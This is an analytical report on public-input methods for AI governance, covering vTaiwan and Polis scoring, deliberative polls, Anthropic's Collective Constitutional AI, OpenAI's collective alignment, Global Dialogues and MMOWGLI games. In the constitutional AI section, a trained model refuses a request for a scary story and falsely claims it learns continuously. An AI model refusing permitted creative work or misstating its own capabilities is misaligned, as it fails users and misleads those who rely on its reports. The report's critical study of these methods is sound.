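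Repeating the same format in different countries gives similar results. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, describes one-day workshops held in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia in 2024, with 284 participants in all. More than 90% wanted legally binding rules, both for AI that generates content and for AI that analyses faces. Germans and Indians were more critical of face analysis than Bolivians, Nigerians and Japanese. Because the populations differed, the workshops don't test whether two panels from the same country would agree. Participants were also largely self-selected and worked from the same worksheets, which may have made their answers more alike.

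A proper test would compare several panels, which the Belgian organisers could probably have filled from their 1,170 volunteers. Two panels that heard the same experts would show how much the recommendations depend on the members, and a third with different experts and moderators would show how much they depend on the organisers. Independent readers could compare the recommendations without knowing which panel wrote them.

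## vTaiwan and Polis: open online consultation in Taiwan

An open online consultation lets anyone take part, even for just a few minutes, whereas a citizens' assembly asks a few dozen people to give up several days. The best-known example of an open online consultation is vTaiwan, which began in 2014. According to The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, Taiwan's government asked g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of civic-minded technologists, to design a way to listen to the public nationwide.

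### From a proposal to a rule

An issue usually goes ahead on vTaiwan only if the government sponsors it or approves of action on it, according to Participedia, an online database of public-participation projects. Staff at a government-affiliated institute rewrite the proposal without jargon. Early discussions produce a varied set of statements, which anyone can vote on and add to in Polis. The organisers then bring the affected groups together to work on the statements that won support from opposing sides. According to *Conversation Networks* (2025), officials turn the results into policy.

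One early consultation was about how Taiwan should regulate Uber. The organisers made sure that Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers all took part, and the results informed national policy on ride-hailing.

vTaiwan's supporters report a high success rate. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* counts 28 issues, 80% of which led to legislative action, and about 200,000 users at the peak, or 1% of the population. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation. Neither figure shows how many recommendations officials adopted, or what they would have done without the consultation. Since most issues needed official backing to start, a high rate of action was likely from the outset.

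vTaiwan's influence then faded. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped to create it, said that it had not been used for any major decision since 2018 and that legislators "don't take it seriously" because the government does not have to adopt its recommendations (quoted in Noveck, *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*). By 2025 volunteers were running vTaiwan without direct government support, according to a case study quoted on the Japanese-language page *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025).

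The volunteers still hold consultations. In December 2024, they and the organisation that manages Taiwan's internet addresses asked what the country should consider when regulating AI. People voted in Polis, then met for a workshop that tracked how their opinions shifted. The organisers wanted to inform a planned basic law on AI, but legislators did not have to respond.

### How Polis turns votes into groups

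Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software, which they helped to develop, analyses the votes.

In each person's row of the vote table, agree becomes +1, disagree −1 and pass 0. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything. The software fills each gap with the statement's average vote. If only two people have voted on a statement, one agreeing and one passing, everyone else gets 0.5. The software leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements, since their rows would consist almost entirely of averages.

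With 200 statements, each person's row contains 200 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map. People who vote alike end up close together, but the map leaves out disagreement in any other direction. People who voted on few statements tend to land near the centre, so the software moves them outwards by a factor of √(total statements / statements voted on). Someone who voted on 50 of 200 statements is moved to twice their original distance from the centre.

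The software then looks for clusters on the map. It picks some central points, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. It tries two, three, four and five groups and favors the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. It never tries a single group, so it divides even people who agree on nearly everything into at least two.

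In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis consultations and found that the published groups can't be reproduced from the published votes. Each time new votes arrive, the software starts from its previous result, so the groups depend partly on the order in which people voted. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 consultations. The result matched the published number in 70, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Gelauff argues only that the votes allow more than one reasonable grouping, not that the new groups are more accurate.

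Polis also selects which statement each person sees next, favouring statements that are new, divide the groups or have won agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejected, if the two are equally divisive on the map. This prioritisation helps to find common ground, but an unpopular idea may get few further votes. A bug made the order random from March 2025 to July 2026.

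### What the consensus score rewards

To rank statements, Polis calculates "group-informed consensus". For each group, it works out:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies all the groups' results together. The added numbers give a statement with no votes a neutral value of one half. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

Suppose a consultation on AI licences produces one group of 100 people and another of 50, and everyone votes on two statements.

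| Statement | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 50 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 80% | 81/102 × 41/52 = 0.63 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 80% | 101/102 × 21/52 = 0.40 |

Statements A and B would be equally popular in an opinion poll. Polis ranks A far higher because most of the smaller group did not support B. This ranking is useful to a government looking for a rule that both groups can accept, but the score does not measure how many people want the rule.

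The score also depends on how the software divides people. If it had split the same 150 people differently, so that B had 80% support in both groups, B would have scored 0.63 without anyone changing a vote. More groups mean lower scores. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five, so scores from different consultations are not comparable. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* acknowledges that the choice of groups can change the score significantly.

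*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying the groups' levels of support does not always favour statements supported evenly across groups. In its example, groups of 70 and 30 people vote on statements with 60% support overall. If support is 60% in both groups, the product is 0.36, leaving out the added numbers. If everyone in the smaller group agrees but only 30 of the 70 in the larger one do, the product is 0.43. Polis would therefore rank a statement that most of the larger group does not support above one that wins a majority in both.

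Blair and colleagues suggest dividing participants in many ways instead of one. To score a statement, they would split participants by whether they approve of each of the other statements. The statement would score well if it had support on both sides of many of these splits. In tests on real votes, this approach was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's single set of groups.

### Recursive Public: the vTaiwan method applied to AI

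In 2023, vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, tried a similar process on AI governance in a pilot funded by OpenAI. The project's report, *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), lists 528 people in an international group, 327 in an international youth group and 212 in Taiwan, a total of 1,067. Elsewhere, the report says only that more than 700 people took part in the online consultations.

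The team had no recruitment budget and found participants through a website, social media, professional contacts and newsletters, including one for effective altruists in London. In the international group, 52% of participants came from the UK, about 65% were men, and 52% worked in or around AI. People who work on AI probably have different views from the public on how to regulate it.

The international group proposed priorities for AI governance. Of its 389 statements, 307 received at least 70% agreement. Participants wanted a permanent global forum on AI regulation but rejected a world authority to supervise AI. They agreed by 75 votes to 6 that laws are needed to make the use of AI transparent, though those 81 votes came from a group of 528.

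The other two groups considered whether AI should give different answers about human rights in different countries. In the youth group, only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement. Devine and colleagues conclude that people may agree on broad principles but divide over specific decisions. That is plausible, but the groups differed in their members as well as their questions. In Taiwan, where participants discussed the same question as the youth group, 43 of 75 statements reached 70% agreement. The choice of participants or statements seems to have mattered a great deal.

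The report describes the youth group as split about evenly between universal and local standards, but the group's votes varied with the example. Participants agreed by 144 to 106 that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect religious traditions. They voted 207 to 55 against AI tools giving different answers on women's rights in different countries. A company writing a rule on women's rights would learn more from the second vote than from the report's summary.

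Devine and colleagues acknowledge that they did not aim for a representative sample and that only the Taiwanese group later met in person, with about 40 people attending. The results went to OpenAI, which had not committed to any decision based on them, whereas vTaiwan's process traditionally ended with Taiwan's parliament.

### Taiwan's deliberative poll on AI

In March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs tried a different approach, commissioning a university to run a deliberative poll with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false information. The ministry's *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* describes the event. The organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. They selected participants by age, gender and region, and 447 people attended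 the one-afternoon online event. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) reports that 436 of them completed the questionnaires before and after.

Random invitations did not produce a representative sample. Fewer than 1% of the messages led to a valid response, and 88% of participants had at least a college degree. People who used a computer or the internet at work made up 93% of participants, against a target of about 54%. The organisers also planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals through companies and social networks, so not everyone came from the random draw. Still, random invitations had a clear advantage over an open website, because campaigners could not fill the event by sending a link to their supporters.

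After the discussions and a session with eight experts, participants' support for most of the proposed rules fell.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| Platforms should teach users to recognise AI-generated content | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break information standards until they are fixed | 90.4% | 83.5% |
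| Government should impose large fines for harmful misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |

The change on algorithms is the most important result for anyone writing AI rules. A survey or an open vote would have reported overwhelming support for disclosure, much as Recursive Public did for transparency laws, but a third of that support was gone after one afternoon. The ministry does not explain why, but participants may have heard that disclosure could expose trade secrets or help people evade detection. The ministry's account mentions no control group, but news and being asked the same question twice are unlikely to explain a 27.5-point fall on their own.

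The answers in the last two rows of the table do not settle whether to prefer self-regulation or government supervision, which was one of the poll's four topics. Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could agree that the government should bear primary responsibility and also that platforms should. At least 71% must have agreed with both.

The share of participants who saw AI as having a positive effect on daily life rose by 9 points to 77%, and the share who saw a negative effect rose by 19 points to 35%. Participants also got about half a question more right on average on a knowledge test. Their trust in the ministry that commissioned the event rose by 9 points, but this is weak evidence of what they want from AI rules.

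In April, the ministry discussed the results with international technology companies, which said they were willing to submit their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. The ministry also linked the event to a draft anti-fraud law requiring online advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people. The law took effect on 31 July 2024 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024). However, the ministry describes the draft as matching public expectations, which is a weaker claim than saying that participants changed it.

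### Does it matter who turns up?

Finland held a larger open consultation in September 2025. On Voxit, a platform derived from Polis, 6,429 people voted on 194 statements about AI in public services. Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund that organised it, did not try to make the participants representative of the population. Many had a higher education, and most lived in cities. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, likewise notes that vTaiwan favours educated people who are comfortable with technology.

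Supporters of vTaiwan reply that it was never meant to work like a poll. Devine and colleagues describe its aim as getting the right "voices in the room", so that every affected group can raise objections and help find a solution. For that purpose, one taxi driver with a good argument is more useful than a hundred people with no connection to taxis. But this defence fails when organisers publish percentages as public opinion. Sitra, for example, says that its participants were not representative, yet its summary describes what "Finns" think and hope.

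Open online votes compare well with the usual alternative, a government's request for written comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three such requests about AI. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Academics sent more than half of Colombia's. None of the governments publicised its request widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to the comments. Voxit had more than twelve times as many participants as Australia had submissions, in a country with about a fifth of Australia's population.

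Self-selection isn't built into the software, either. An organiser can invite a representative sample to use Polis, as Anthropic did with about 1,000 Americans.

### Most people skip most statements

Gelauff estimates that the median participant voted on 15% of the available statements in consultations where the list kept growing. The software has to fill in the other 85% or so with averages of other people's votes before it can place that participant in a group. In Finland, more than 1,000 people voted only once, and 27% of participants did not vote often enough to be placed in any group.

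Voxit put 81% of the rest in an "AI-cautious" group and 19% in an "AI-positive" group. A data analyst then examined the same consultation with different methods and found as many optimists as sceptics (38% each), with the other 24% being "critical adopters", who used AI but wanted strong controls. Sitra rightly warns against relying on the exact shares.

The percentages for individual statements are based only on votes that people cast, so the gaps don't affect them. But the people who voted on a particular statement may not be typical of all participants. For example, someone who visited only on the first day could not vote on a statement that appeared a week later.

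Small and colleagues respond that gaps are unavoidable when participants can add statements, and that filling them with averages is a common statistical method. Organisers can also publish the votes so that others can check whether a different method finds the same groups. A shorter list of statements would help too, since the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in consultations where people could realistically finish.

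But shortening the list gives moderators more control over the agenda. Finns proposed more than 560 statements, and the moderators accepted about 170. They rejected some as duplicates, but also rejected many about AI's wider effects on society to keep the discussion on public services. Participants wanted to discuss those effects more than the published list suggests.

### Voting before learning

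Polis participants can vote without reading any briefing. In Gelauff's data, the median first visit lasted about four minutes and produced 28 votes, or less than ten seconds per vote. Sitra did not define AI for participants, so some may have been judging chatbots and others ordinary government software.

Defenders reply that people learn from one another's statements. Devine and colleagues wrote their opening statements to cover a range of views and prepared reading material for the question about human rights. In vTaiwan's full process, the affected groups also hold a discussion after the vote.

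That discussion can improve a proposal, but it informs only the people who attend. Everyone else's votes still reflect what they thought beforehand. The changes of opinion in Taiwan's deliberative poll suggest that voting after the discussion can produce very different results. vTaiwan's organisers could publish a summary of the discussion, ask all the original participants to vote again on the main proposals, and report both results.

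### Can an organised group swing the result?

Polis normally recognises people by a cookie in their browser, so someone who deletes it can vote again. Gelauff excluded two of 271 consultations because of doubts about the integrity of the votes, but some manipulation may leave no obvious trace. A campaign can also influence the results without cheating, by sending the link to its members.

The consensus score protects well against a campaign for a statement. Suppose supporters of statement B in the earlier example recruit 300 people, who all vote for it and join the larger group. Overall support rises from 80% to 93%, but the score stays at 0.40 because opinion in the smaller group has not changed.

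This scoring gives much less protection against a campaign to block a statement. Suppose 30 opponents of statement A join the smaller group and vote against it. Overall support falls from 80% to 67%, while the score drops from 0.63 to 0.40. If the 30 vote alike on enough other statements for the software to treat them as a third group, A's score falls to 0.02. The Computational Democracy Project presents the power of a small, united group as a protection for minorities. It may protect a real minority, but the software cannot distinguish one from a lobby. Even if verified logins stopped people from voting twice, 30 real employees of an AI company could still block a rule that two-thirds of participants support.

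## Alignment assemblies: public input to Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, ran a Polis exercise with a recruited sample of Americans and trained an AI model on the results. Its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, counts the exercise as an alignment assembly.

The term "alignment assembly" refers to a purpose, so the methods vary. The 2023 projects listed in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* include a vTaiwan consultation on generative AI, a ranking of AI risks for OpenAI, and a process on how Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, should respond to AI training. The validity of each process therefore needs to be assessed separately. In several of these projects, a company or government agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it promised to consider the results but did not promise to adopt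 them.

### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution. During training, an AI model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the chatbot learns to respond more like the chosen responses. Changing the principles should therefore change how the chatbot responds.

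*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to get a list of principles for an AI from the public. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race, which its tools did not track. Participants voted on statements about what the AI should do, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which staff turned into 75 principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this took many decisions.

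Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had read about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. Pilots without this screen had attracted more spam. They assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but far fewer may have recently both read about generative AI and discussed it. Without the screen, more participants would probably have been unsure and voted "pass", which lowers a statement's score. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) more cautiously describes the intended sample as "roughly representative".

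Staff also wrote 21 seed statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. At least nine of the 21, including five of those seven, appear in the public's constitution in nearly the same words. Huang and colleagues think the seed statements made little difference, since voters eventually had 275 statements to consider. Participants did approve the nine, but other seed statements might have produced a list less like Anthropic's own.

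Moderators removed about three-quarters of the submissions. Many of these were duplicates or nonsense, but some described behavior that a new constitution could not produce, such as an AI reporting illegal activity. An AI agent with an email account could now report a crime, so a vote on that statement would be useful.

Staff chose among the remaining 275 statements using Polis's consensus score, which multiplies together the levels of agreement in each opinion group. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They matched the number in Anthropic's constitution because they thought training was more likely to work with a similar list. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in both groups Polis found.

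This cut-off was less precise than it looks because each statement received at most about 139 votes on average, roughly 49 of them from the smaller group. A statement whose true score was at the cut-off could have scored anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.83 by chance alone. The median score was 0.70, so chance probably decided whether many statements were included.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The score is stricter than that, because it requires more than a bare majority in each group. But it does not protect a minority spread across both groups, and the constitution gives no guidance where the groups disagree. For example, participants were divided on whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so staff included neither that statement nor its opposite. A chatbot still has to answer questions that involve both the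 common good and liberty, and asking participants to choose between responses to such questions would have given Anthropic more useful guidance.

Staff then merged similar statements, turning ten about bias and objectivity into four, so that an idea would not count for more just because several people had proposed it. But Anthropic's own constitution repeats ideas, and uses the word "harmless" six times, so the two lists differ in emphasis as well as content. If staff had kept the public's duplicates, objectivity would have had more weight in training.

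Finally, they rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing responses. Several statements that AI should never control or rule humans became "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." This turned prohibitions into a preference that a bad response can satisfy if the alternative is more controlling.

### Did the model do what the public asked?

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two were almost equally good at general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4% on a standard test) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness, but judged the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to choosing it in about 53% of comparisons.

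The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability, which its constitution mentions and the standard one does not. But it was 2 to 3 percentage points worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality.

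Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow a specific principle.

Some of the published responses suggest that a model can follow a principle in ways its supporters did not intend. When the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the public's model refused. Its constitution favours the "least scary" response, but people who voted for that may have been thinking of threatening chatbots rather than horror fiction. In another test, the model's output stated that it learned continuously and became smarter with more data, which fits a principle about learning from mistakes. The standard model's answer, that it could not learn from experience, was more accurate.

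Huang and colleagues report high agreement among participants and suggest that public input could overcome partisan divides. But like the Recursive Public team, they note that people who agree on broad principles may not agree on specific cases. A good test would be to show the participants unlabelled responses from both models and ask which they prefer. If they did not favour the model trained on their own principles, the process of turning their votes into training would have failed at some step.

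### Ranking AI risks for OpenAI

The exercise with OpenAI took place in June 2023. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans, matched to the census by age, gender, income and region, compared pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, including all of the top five, and staff wrote the other 92. The highest-ranked statement was a warning against over-reliance on something people don't understand. The second was a call for sufficient regulation, and the lowest-ranked was a call to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild".

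The organisers concluded that people want regulation. That is probably right, given the surveys on the subject, but this ranking is weak evidence. Each statement's score depends on how often it beat other statements, so the top score of 67 does not mean that 67% of people agreed with it. Adding unpopular statements to the list would raise the score without changing anyone's opinion. Also, few people would oppose "sufficient" regulation, since each person can decide what is sufficient.

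Moderators also removed a statement that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, because they could not act on it. Keeping it would have shown whether participants preferred stopping AI to regulating it.

Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI. The organisers had picked them from the first few people who expressed interest, so their comments help explain the concern about over-reliance but don't show how common it is.

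### Writing a policy and then voting on it

OpenAI also supported a project that produced complete policies. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) developed guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each set took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 Americans.

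In a "collective dialogue", participants read about an issue, write answers to open questions and rate some of one another's answers. Software predicts how they would have rated the rest. Konya and colleagues ranked the answers by their lowest level of agreement in any demographic group. An answer with 90% agreement among Democrats and 60% among Republicans would score no more than 60%.

OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the best answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the team chose 7 to 15 of them. After experts and another group of participants suggested changes, the team recruited about 1,000 people to vote on the final version. Support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars. It was at least 70% in every demographic group the team measured.

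The final vote is a strength because it tested whether people accepted the policy that staff, experts and software had drawn from the earlier answers. The public's constitution for Claude was never put to such a vote. But voters in the final vote considered only one policy, and polls on other AI rules suggest that support can fall when people have an attractive alternative. The team also found its experts through personal networks, and different experts might have produced different guidelines.

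Konya and colleagues report that support for a policy always rose after people had evaluated its clauses one by one, and they treat this as basic evidence of deliberation. The rise could also be an effect of question order, because someone who has just approved ten clauses may feel inconsistent rejecting the whole policy.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since extended collective dialogues to people around the world. In its *Global Dialogues*, participants spend 15 to 60 minutes answering questions about AI and responding to other people's views. Some questions recur in every round to track changes over time, and partners such as AI companies can add their own. Prolific, which recruits the participants, says a new round runs every two months.

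Replying to a reader, the Collective Intelligence Project described the sixth round as a "stratified representative sample" of 1,000 people from around 70 countries. But in *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield (2026), from the same organisation, counts 1,037 people from about 60 countries and calls the sampling "purposive", which means that recruiters select people to fit a target instead of drawing them at random.

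Hadfield's index compares each group's share of the sample with its share of the world's population:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two shares, ignoring sign)

A sample that perfectly matches the world's population scores 1. Over seven rounds, the average score was 0.99 for gender alone but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. To match the world on those combinations, about two-thirds of each sample would have to come from different groups. There are 2,699 of these groups, so even an ideal sample of 1,000 people could score only about 0.79.

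Weighting can correct for the mismatch only for groups that appear in the sample, and it reduces precision. Hadfield calculates that an average round is as informative about the world as a random sample of 189 people, which has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. After weighting for country and for urban or rural residence, the equivalent sample drops to about 96 people and the margin rises to 10 points, because online surveys reach so few rural people.

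These calculations cover only demographics, and repeating the survey cannot reveal self-selection, because the same bias would recur in each round. In the sixth round, 38% said that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The organisers say this figure has held steady in every round, which makes it unlikely to be due to chance but does not show that 38% of the world agrees.

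### Do two studies of AI agents confirm each other?

The sixth round was about AI agents, the subject of Stanford's forum in November 2025. The results look similar.

| | Global Dialogues, sixth round | Stanford forum |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,037 in about 60 countries | 503 in India and the United States |
| Method | Collective dialogue | Deliberative poll |
| Permission | About 80% preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if slower | More open to high-risk tasks with safeguards such as final approval by the user |
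| Other safeguards | 94% of those who use AI daily at work wanted a person to step in after an error | Wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent |

Both groups wanted to keep control over important actions, which is some evidence that the preference does not depend on a single format. But the questions were too different for the agreement to count as validation. The figure of about 80% in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* comes from a choice between permission and speed, while the forum's finding is about whether safeguards make risky uses more acceptable. Someone could prefer an agent that asks permission and still not want any agent to handle their medical care. The published summaries of the forum also give no percentages to compare with the 80%.

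The studies were not independent. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the organisers developed the sixth round "in close partnership" with the forum. The round's findings then informed the forum, and the Collective Intelligence Project helped to vet the forum's briefing, so both studies could share blind spots.

Stanford FSI announced another forum for 2026. Asking the same questions in both studies would allow a proper comparison, especially if Stanford reported Americans' and Indians' answers before and after deliberation. If the answers agreed before deliberation, that would suggest recruitment made little difference, and any later change could be compared with the change in a control group.

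### What the companies did with the results

The public exercise led Anthropic to make at least one change to its products. *Model Card Claude 3* describes how Anthropic trained the models partly with Constitutional AI, to which it added a principle from the exercise on respect for disability rights. The public thus directly influenced a commercial chatbot, but only slightly, since the public's constitution had 75 principles. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a new constitution for Claude, which Anthropic presents as its own current thinking.

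In response to the 2023 risk ranking, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it was already doing, but did not commit to a particular test or rule.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot responses, four at a time. The company compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its chatbots should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

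Ranking actual responses avoids some of the vagueness of principles such as "be respectful". But OpenAI acknowledges that the AI model had already learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Participants also had to read English, which probably made the samples from some countries unusually well educated.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that its researchers drew from the rankings, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible. It did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. Asking would have been easy, and it matters most for the changes OpenAI adopted, because the company can now present them as the public's wishes.

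*Democracy and AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, claims wider influence for Weval, the organisation's project for testing AI models. It says the tests affected model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025. That may be true, but it is the organisers' own assessment. The disability principle is better evidence of influence, because outsiders can trace it from a public vote to a rule in a company's constitution.

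## Superstruct and MMOWGLI: scenario games with thousands of players

Anyone who wants to know the opinions of a scenario game's players has to infer them from stories, replies and plans, whereas the Americans whose votes were turned into a constitution for Claude were asked directly how an AI should behave. Two mass games, Superstruct and MMOWGLI, show how hard that inference is. The Institute for the Future, a non-profit research group in California, created Superstruct and helped to design MMOWGLI.

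### Superstruct: 23 years to extinction

In autumn 2008, the Institute for the Future invited the public to imagine themselves in 2019. The game opened with a fictional press release, preserved in the institute's *Superstruct! Play the Game, Invent the Future*, in which a supercomputer simulation predicted that humanity would die out within 23 years. The institute's *Superstruct* (2008) contains the full scenario, which attributes the danger to five "superthreats": pandemic disease, a collapsing food system, a struggle over energy, the misuse of surveillance and information, and mass migration. No single threat could end humanity, but the five combined would unless people acted.

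Players described how their families, towns and professions might respond, according to the Institute for the Future's *Massively Multiplayer Forecasting Games* (2008). They wrote blogs, made videos and debated in forums set in 2019. They also invented "superstructures", new kinds of organisation that other players could join. The institute's *Superstruct* follow-up post reports more than 7,000 players, 1,000 stories, 500 discussions and 500 superstructures. With about one story for every seven players, most players probably never wrote one.

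Staff then spent five months analysing this material to answer their own question about the next phase in the evolution of human organisation. The results included a handbook, long-range scenarios and seven strategies. The Institute for the Future's *Superstruct Strategy* (2009) includes the advice to "give others freedom to make independent improvements". A company might find that useful, but it does not show how many players believed it or whether any disagreed. For its survey of innovation that year, the institute used "more traditional survey research methods", according to its *Superstructing the Next Decade*.

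The institute's summaries contain little about who the players were. One player kept critical notes, which the arts and research network FoAM published as *superstruct report martin*. The player thought that Americans and Europeans of a certain age dominated the game and that few doctors or farmers took part, although about 60% of the profiles seemed to be from people imagining themselves as small sustainable farmers in 2019. If this one player's impression was right, the game recorded what a fairly narrow group enjoyed imagining.

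### A round of MMOWGLI

MMOWGLI stands for Massive Multiplayer Online Wargame Leveraging the Internet. The US Office of Naval Research developed it with the Institute for the Future from an existing platform called Foresight Engine, according to the institute's *Collaborative Forecasting Games*. The first game, in 2011, was about Somali piracy. *One in a Million* (Bellonio, 2018) describes a later game about AI in detail.

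That game took place in 2017 and was about the technological singularity, which its opening video described as the emergence of greater-than-human intelligence through technology. The video was followed by two questions that stayed the same throughout the game: what forms of teamwork between humans and machines the Navy might develop, and what new ways of organising it should consider as the world became more complex.

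Players answered on "idea cards" of up to 140 characters. Anyone could reply with a card that expanded the idea, countered it, adapted it to another use or explored it with a question, and others could reply in turn. Moderators called game masters posted new prompts each day and marked some cards "super interesting". In the second stage, selected players turned promising cards into action plans that explained who would do what, and how. Other players commented on the plans and could rate them with one, two or three thumbs up, but not with a thumbs down.

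Brutzman, who led the software's development, explains in *MMOWGLI Game for Crowd-sourcing Counter-Piracy Solutions* that players earn exploration points only when other people respond to their cards. Players can also earn implementation points by contributing to an action plan, according to *How Gamification Can Break Down Bureaucracy and Address Real World Problems* (2016), and a leaderboard shows who is ahead.

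### How an unpopular card can win

Suppose 200 people play a game like this about AI licences. One player writes a card that reads "Let an AI system grant and revoke all AI licences, with no appeal to a human", and another writes "Require a licence to train the largest AI models". In a private vote, 10% of the players would support the first card and 80% would support the second. For simplicity, each reply is worth one point.

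Most people who like the ordinary card agree silently and move on, because they have little to add and silent agreement earns no points. The provocative card annoys people, so they answer it. Replying to a busy card also gives critics an audience, and so a chance to earn points themselves. At the end of the first day, a game master marks the provocative card "super interesting", which brings in more readers.

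| | Ordinary card | Provocative card |
|---|---|---|
| Support in a private vote | 80% | 10% |
| Replies that expand it | 6 | 3 |
| Replies that counter it | 3 | 24 |
| Replies that adapt it | 2 | 5 |
| Replies that explore it | 1 | 8 |
| Points after one day | 12 | 40 |
| Further replies on day two | 3 | 20 |
| Final points | 15 | 60 |

The provocative card finishes with four times as many points but only an eighth as much support. On the first day, 24 of its 40 points came from people arguing against it.

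This is not a problem if the aim is to find ideas. One of the replies might suggest that an AI system could draft licensing decisions for an official to sign, and that could become a sensible action plan. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the card's top ranking that the players wanted AI to run the licensing system.

That mistake is easy to make because the U.S. Navy's call for players for the 2017 game said that "especially popular" ideas could become action plans. Bellonio compared the 42 action plans with the rest of the roughly 8,000 cards and found that the ideas behind the plans had attracted significantly more replies. There was no significant difference in how many cards the players behind those ideas had written or how many badges they had won. Bellonio concludes that game masters chose ideas by the number of replies. But a game master's attention could also have attracted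 the replies, or a good idea may attract both. On any of these explanations, the plans that reached the Navy came disproportionately from ideas that players had discussed, but did not necessarily support.

The choice of plans also depended on who chose them. Bellonio used text-analysis software to sort the themes of the same cards into popular, emerging and anomalous, and treated the emerging ones as the most likely source of new ideas. Only 19 of the 42 plans fell into the emerging category.

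### How many people really played

Brutzman gives figures for the early games. LexLeader's *Strategic Thinkers Needed to Make the World Safer* gives figures for a later game, which a naval aviation centre ran to plan for 2030.

| Game | Invited | Played | Idea cards | Cards per player | Action plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy, May to July 2011 | 2,200 | 832 | 5,142 | 6 | 28 |
| Piracy, 7–9 November 2011 | 7,500 | 920 | 5,608 | 6 | 18 |
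| Piracy, 10–13 November 2011 | 7,500 | 413 | 4,228 | 10 | 22 |
| Energy, May 2012 | 797 | 561 | 5,121 | 9 | 37 |
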